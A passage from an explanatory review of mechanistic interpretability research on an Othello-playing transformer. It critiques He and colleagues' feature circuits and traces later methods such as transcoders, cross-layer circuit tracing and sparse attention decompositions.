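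A bilinear score can easily turn this into the right attention pattern. Let $p$ be 1 for a black move and −1 for a white one, and let the score be

$$s_{ij} = -p_i\, p_j$$

The score is 1 if the two moves have different colours and −1 if they have the same colour. After the softmax, each of the opponent's moves gets $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much weight as each of the player's own. The same formula works for both players.

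The actual head may do something like this, but the evidence comes from decomposing only one score. The alternating pattern also requires token 12, another black move, to score lower than token 13, and He and colleagues don't show which features lower its score. They also don't decompose the scores of heads 5 and 2 in the next layer, which did the copying in the first circuit.

### A circuit that recognises a flipped disc

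The third circuit explains part of the first, namely how L1M379 comes to indicate by the end of layer 1 that c-3 has flipped. The black disc on c-3 flips only because it lies on a diagonal between White's new disc on b-4 and the white disc on d-2.

He and colleagues used ADC to trace L1M379 back through the MLP. The three largest contributors were features from attention layer 0, one for each of the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8 (d-2, c-3 and b-4). An MLP works within a single token position, so the attention layer must have brought information about the two earlier moves to the position of move 8. They interpret this as attention supplying information about the three discs and their colours, and the MLP then acting as an AND gate that detects the white-black-white line.

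An AND gate would produce large contributions from all three features, but so would a simple average, $(a+b+c)/3$. If one input is missing, however, the AND gate's output drops from 1 to 0, while the average drops only to 2/3.

The paper doesn't report testing this, either by removing one of the features or by finding positions with only two of the three discs in place. An AND gate is likely, because under the rules two of the three discs don't cause a flip, and the model is rarely wrong about legal moves, but it is still an inference from the list of contributors. The three features also leave half of L1M379 unexplained, because it also represents d-4 as mine, and d-4 isn't on the diagonal.

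This flip was also easy to recognise. All three discs had been placed in the last three moves and none had changed colour before move 8, so each disc's colour was that of the player who had placed it. Later in a game, a disc at the end of a line may have flipped several times. The first attention layer doesn't have access to the disc's current colour, because its input contains only the moves and their positions. The model must recognise such flips in another way, probably in later layers. This fits with results from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a probe to detect flipped discs in the larger model. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, rose from 75% at the earliest layer to 97% at the best one.

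### One feature from two heads

He and colleagues split the three layer-0 features by attention head. Heads 6 and 7 both contribute to L0A629, while the other two features come from head 7 alone.

The first claim is that specific heads supply the colour of each disc. The paper calls the split "strong evidence" for this, but the evidence is weaker than that. Head 7 contributes to all three features, which concern two white discs and a black one, so its contribution alone doesn't reveal a disc's colour. Head 6 might distinguish the colours, or head 7 might attend to the two players' moves with different strengths, but the paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

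He and colleagues also conclude that heads 6 and 7 are an example of attention superposition, in which several heads share a function that no single head performs alone. A researcher who examined either head alone would see only part of what produces L0A629, mixed with whatever else that head does. He and colleagues looked for the same effect in the first circuit and found no significant sign of it, so the evidence from Othello comes from one feature on one input.

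The case for superposition also depends on L0A629 being a single feature. If the dictionary has merged two features that are often active together, each head might perform its own function, and nothing would be in superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) cites the Othello result as evidence of attention superposition, provided that each dictionary feature has one meaning. It adds stronger evidence from language models, where about 25% of the extracted attention units were spread over several heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reached a similar view from preliminary experiments that restricted each learned feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

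## How the paper was received and what followed, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team recommended the paper in its March 2024 update, in a list of work by other groups. The team summarised the circuit that recognises a flipped disc and thought other people studying Othello might find the labelling interface useful. OpenMOSS's project page gives venues for several later OpenMOSS papers but none for this one.

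The recommendation came with a reservation about the dictionaries, which have an average of 60 to 100 active features. In Anthropic's experience, features in dictionaries this dense tend to mix several meanings when they are only weakly active. The team wanted to see the specificity and sensitivity tests that Bricken and colleagues had used. For a feature labelled "c-3 is mine", specificity is how often c-3 is mine when the feature is active at a given strength, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when c-3 is mine. The team also asked for sparser dictionaries, which might give clearer circuits that better predict the effect of removing a feature.

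Anthropic also asked how the model works out the board in so few steps. The obvious method is to play through the moves in order, which takes 60 steps for 60 moves. A transformer with $L$ layers can do only about $2L$ calculations in sequence, or 12 for a six-layer model, so it must have learned some parallel shortcut. The one flip that He and colleagues traced was too simple to reveal that shortcut.

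### How much of the board the features recover

A test published in March 2024 counted the board features in a dictionary trained on a different Othello model, which had 8 layers and a width of 512. The dictionary was a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 6. Probes found 180 directions for "this square is empty", "mine" or "theirs", excluding the four central squares, where the probes did worse. Only 9 of the 180 had a matching feature, and all 9 were for empty squares. Training on earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights raised the count to 33.

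A feature counted as a match if its AUROC was above 0.9. This means that, over 90% of the time, the feature is more active on a random board where the statement is true than on a random one where it is false.

The low count doesn't directly contradict the Othello paper, which made a claim about types of feature, while this test checked the board square by square. The autoencoder also covered everything the model had computed so far, not the output of a single layer, and the model was worse, with an error rate of about 5%. But poor training probably isn't the main reason for the low count, because another group got very similar results on Li and colleagues' original network. One commenter noted that He and colleagues hadn't measured what proportion of the probe directions they recovered, so there is no figure to compare with the 33.

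The sparsity penalty may explain some of the missing features. Suppose two squares have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active with strength 1. With two separate features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for the combination points along the diagonal and needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If the two squares are often active together, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning the combination, even if the model represents the squares separately. One feature in the 1,024-feature dictionary was most active when five squares in a row were all white.

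In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original eight-layer Othello network and scored them with two measures that help separate missing information from combined information. The coverage score is the average F1 score of the single feature that best predicts each square's state. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from all the features together that are right about some square at least 95% of the time.

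| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If many features stand for combinations, that would explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.95. Suppose three features are each active on a different third of the boards where d-3 is mine, and never otherwise. Each one alone has an F1 score of 0.5, but together they identify d-3 perfectly. L2A474, the feature for six neighbouring squares in the first circuit that He and colleagues traced, fits this pattern. The dictionaries therefore contain most of the information about the board, but often not in the form a person would choose. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties researchers think to test.

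### Features become harder to describe with depth

In a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tested the features of a model much like He and colleagues'. Zhang's model also has 6 layers and a width of 128, but it plays on a 6-by-6 board. Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP layer, then fitted a decision tree to each feature. The tree predicts whether the feature is active using yes-or-no questions about the game, chosen from about 700 prepared by hand.

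In layer 0, trees predicted 58.1% of the transcoder features almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. The proportion fell to 16.7%, 10.4%, 4.9%, 4.1% and 1.8% in layers 1 to 5. For autoencoders on the residual stream, it fell less steeply, from 35.8% to 6.8%.

The threshold is strict, and 71% of the layer-5 transcoder features still scored above 0.9, but most of those needed deep trees that Zhang considered too complicated for a person to understand. Some features may also have a simple meaning that the 700 questions don't cover. The decline still matters for the Othello paper because its three circuits all lie in the first three layers. Zhang concludes that tracing the complete computation is "currently impossible" in this model, since a circuit needs understandable features at every depth.

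The thesis also bears on whether Othello itself makes dictionaries dense, as He and colleagues believed. Zhang's transcoders for layers 0 to 4 had only about 10 to 30 active features per position, and swapping them in left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. Layer 5 had about 228. This suggests that the early and middle layers don't need dense dictionaries, although a smaller board has less to represent. Unlike He and colleagues, Zhang trained the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions, so they could ignore information that doesn't affect the next move.

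Zhang also altered features directly, which the Othello paper did not do. In one test, Zhang switched off a layer-0 feature for "the move is 32" and switched on one for "the move is 18". The probability of a move that is legal only after move 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of moves legal only after move 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. In another test, Zhang switched off nine layer-4 features for an opposing disc, and the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. The same kind of edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Because all six experiments used the same game, they show that individual features can affect the output but not how often they do.

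### From fixed gates to transcoders

The method itself changed within three months. In May 2024, Ge and colleagues replaced the fixed-gate approximation with transcoders and moved from Othello to the language model GPT-2 small. Under ADC, the link from an earlier feature $k$ to an MLP feature $Y$ changes with the input, because the gates do. A transcoder has no hidden neurons between its input and its features. It computes feature $Y$ as $\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_Y x + b_Y)$, where $\mathbf{e}_Y$ now reads the input of the MLP layer and not its output. The strength of the link is then just

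$$\mathbf{e}_Y \mathbf{d}_k$$

This number is the same for every input. If a feature was the main cause of $Y$ in one sentence, it will probably activate $Y$ in another, unless something else suppresses $Y$ there.

ADC uses the model's own MLP weights, while a transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the MLP layer. The drawback of a transcoder is that it may produce nearly the same outputs through a different computation. A circuit traced through it would then describe the transcoder's computation instead of the MLP's.

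Ge and colleagues also automated the choice of which features to keep. Ordinary attribution calculates every feature's contribution to the output and then discards the features that contribute too little. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, discards those features as the backward pass reaches them, so effects that pass through a discarded feature don't count toward the contributions of features further back. On 20 prompts, Hierarchical Attribution consistently preserved more of the output than ordinary attribution for circuits of the same size.

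They also proved that the contributions of a circuit's starting points add up to the activation of the feature or logit at its end. This makes it possible to calculate, without removing anything from the model, how much of the output a circuit accounts for. The Othello paper had no such measure for a whole circuit. The total still describes only the version of the model that contains transcoders.

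Examples from GPT-2 small showed more clearly what features add. In one sentence, "WebM" appears twice, and at the second "Web" the model predicts "M" by copying it from the first occurrence. A single feature for the token "M" contributed 35% of the activation of the feature that does the copying, and seven related features contributed another 33%. The attention score came mainly from pairing "this token is Web" at the current position with "the previous token was Web" at the earlier "M". The decomposition of attention scores that had found move colours in Othello therefore also explained a familiar mechanism in a language model.

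In another example, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Swapping the first two names changes neither the answer nor the attention heads that produce it, but Ge and colleagues found that the features were completely different. The model relied on a feature for a name that follows "and" when Mary came second, and on one for the likely main topic of the text when Mary came first. An analysis by attention head would have missed this difference. They warn that their circuits, like those for Othello, are specific to particular inputs.

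An experiment presented as an update of the earlier patch-free work also applied the approach to Othello. It used a three-layer model of the 6-by-6 game, with transcoders for the MLP layers and autoencoders for attention. Because transcoder links don't depend on the input, the author could build a graph of possible connections from the weights alone. One path ran from the logit for the corner A1 back to a feature for "A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine", one of the patterns that make A1 legal. He et al. hadn't shown a circuit that reached a logit. The new path was still a hypothesis, because the author left patching for future work.

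### Testing traced circuits by intervention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied similar ideas to an 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. As in the Othello paper, they fixed the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation step so that the contributions to each feature add up exactly. They credit Elhage and colleagues with the idea of fixing attention, and name a paper by Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues' follow-up to the Othello paper as the closest to their own. That follow-up is the documented link between the Othello paper and *Circuit Tracing*.

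Their transcoders are "cross-layer", meaning a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. This shortens circuits in which similar features pass on the same information from layer to layer. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. They also group features with related meanings by hand. He and colleagues had found the same redundancy in Othello-GPT.

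Ameisen and colleagues then tested their graphs on the original model. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation (Spearman) was 0.72, so features with more predicted influence usually had larger effects. Predictions were less reliable over longer distances. One layer after a change, the original model and its replacement responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over later layers.

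Some of these checks are much easier to pass than others. Suppose feature A activates B, which activates C, and A's direct contribution to B is 1. With attention fixed, that contribution is the product of A's strength and some constant matrices, so setting A to zero must lower B's pre-threshold value by 1. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Checking whether C also falls is a real test, because the change has to pass through the original model's MLP layers, which may not respond as the transcoders do.

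By the same reasoning, removing one of the three attention features that feed L1M379 would be a more informative test of the Othello circuits than removing L1M379 and checking its direct contribution to L2A474. The attention features act on L1M379 through the model's real neurons, whose gates can change when a feature is removed. L1M379 contributes directly to L2A474 through the OV circuit, which is linear once attention is fixed, so that test would reveal little.

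### Why a head attends where it does

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves unexplained why heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. They found many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless", and noted that older methods could explain the "Aunt Sally" case.

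One way to fill the gap is to break attention scores into pairs of features, as the Othello paper had done. Ameisen and colleagues saw two difficulties with this: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and studying one head at a time can mislead if several heads share a function, as heads 6 and 7 seemed to in Othello. Four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, again in terms of interacting features.

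In their 2025 paper, which cited the Othello result, He, Wang and colleagues addressed the sharing between attention heads with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces the layer's heads with a larger set of simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. Complete replacement models, which followed in February 2026, replace both attention and MLP layers with sparse parts.

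There remains the competition between tokens in the softmax, which He and colleagues had left unexplained. Part of it is easy to express, because the ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = s_{ij} - s_{il}$$

The right-hand side splits into contributions from features just as a single score does, and a feature that raises both scores equally cancels out. This explains why a head prefers token $j$ to token $l$, but the analyst still has to choose which tokens to compare. By 2026, some circuit-tracing methods accounted for the competition between tokens without patching.

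*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) argues that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Its method looks for a few directions along which the current token and an earlier one must match to produce a high attention score. In language models, it found such directions for categories of meaning and for binding, the linking of items that belong together.

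### Circuits made of neurons

All these methods rest on the assumption that individual neurons are a poor starting point and that a dictionary is worth training. Ameisen and colleagues trained one, but they write that one can run the rest of their procedure on MLP neurons and still learn something useful. They also observed that neurons become easier to interpret the more active they are.

Work on Othello models offers some support for using neurons. Zhang reports that Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to the raw MLP neurons of an Othello model. For nearly half of the neurons in layer 5, a tree of at most four successive questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Zhang argues that neurons' mixed meanings limit how well such trees can fit them, and that sparse features remove this limit. Comparing the two sets of results isn't fair, because Singh and colleagues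 predicted how active a neuron was, while Zhang predicted only whether a feature was active.

The challenge became more serious in 2026, with evidence that circuits of raw neurons can be as sparse as circuits of dictionary features. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. ADC already splits into one contribution per neuron, so the fixed-gate part of He and colleagues' method could be used without dictionaries.
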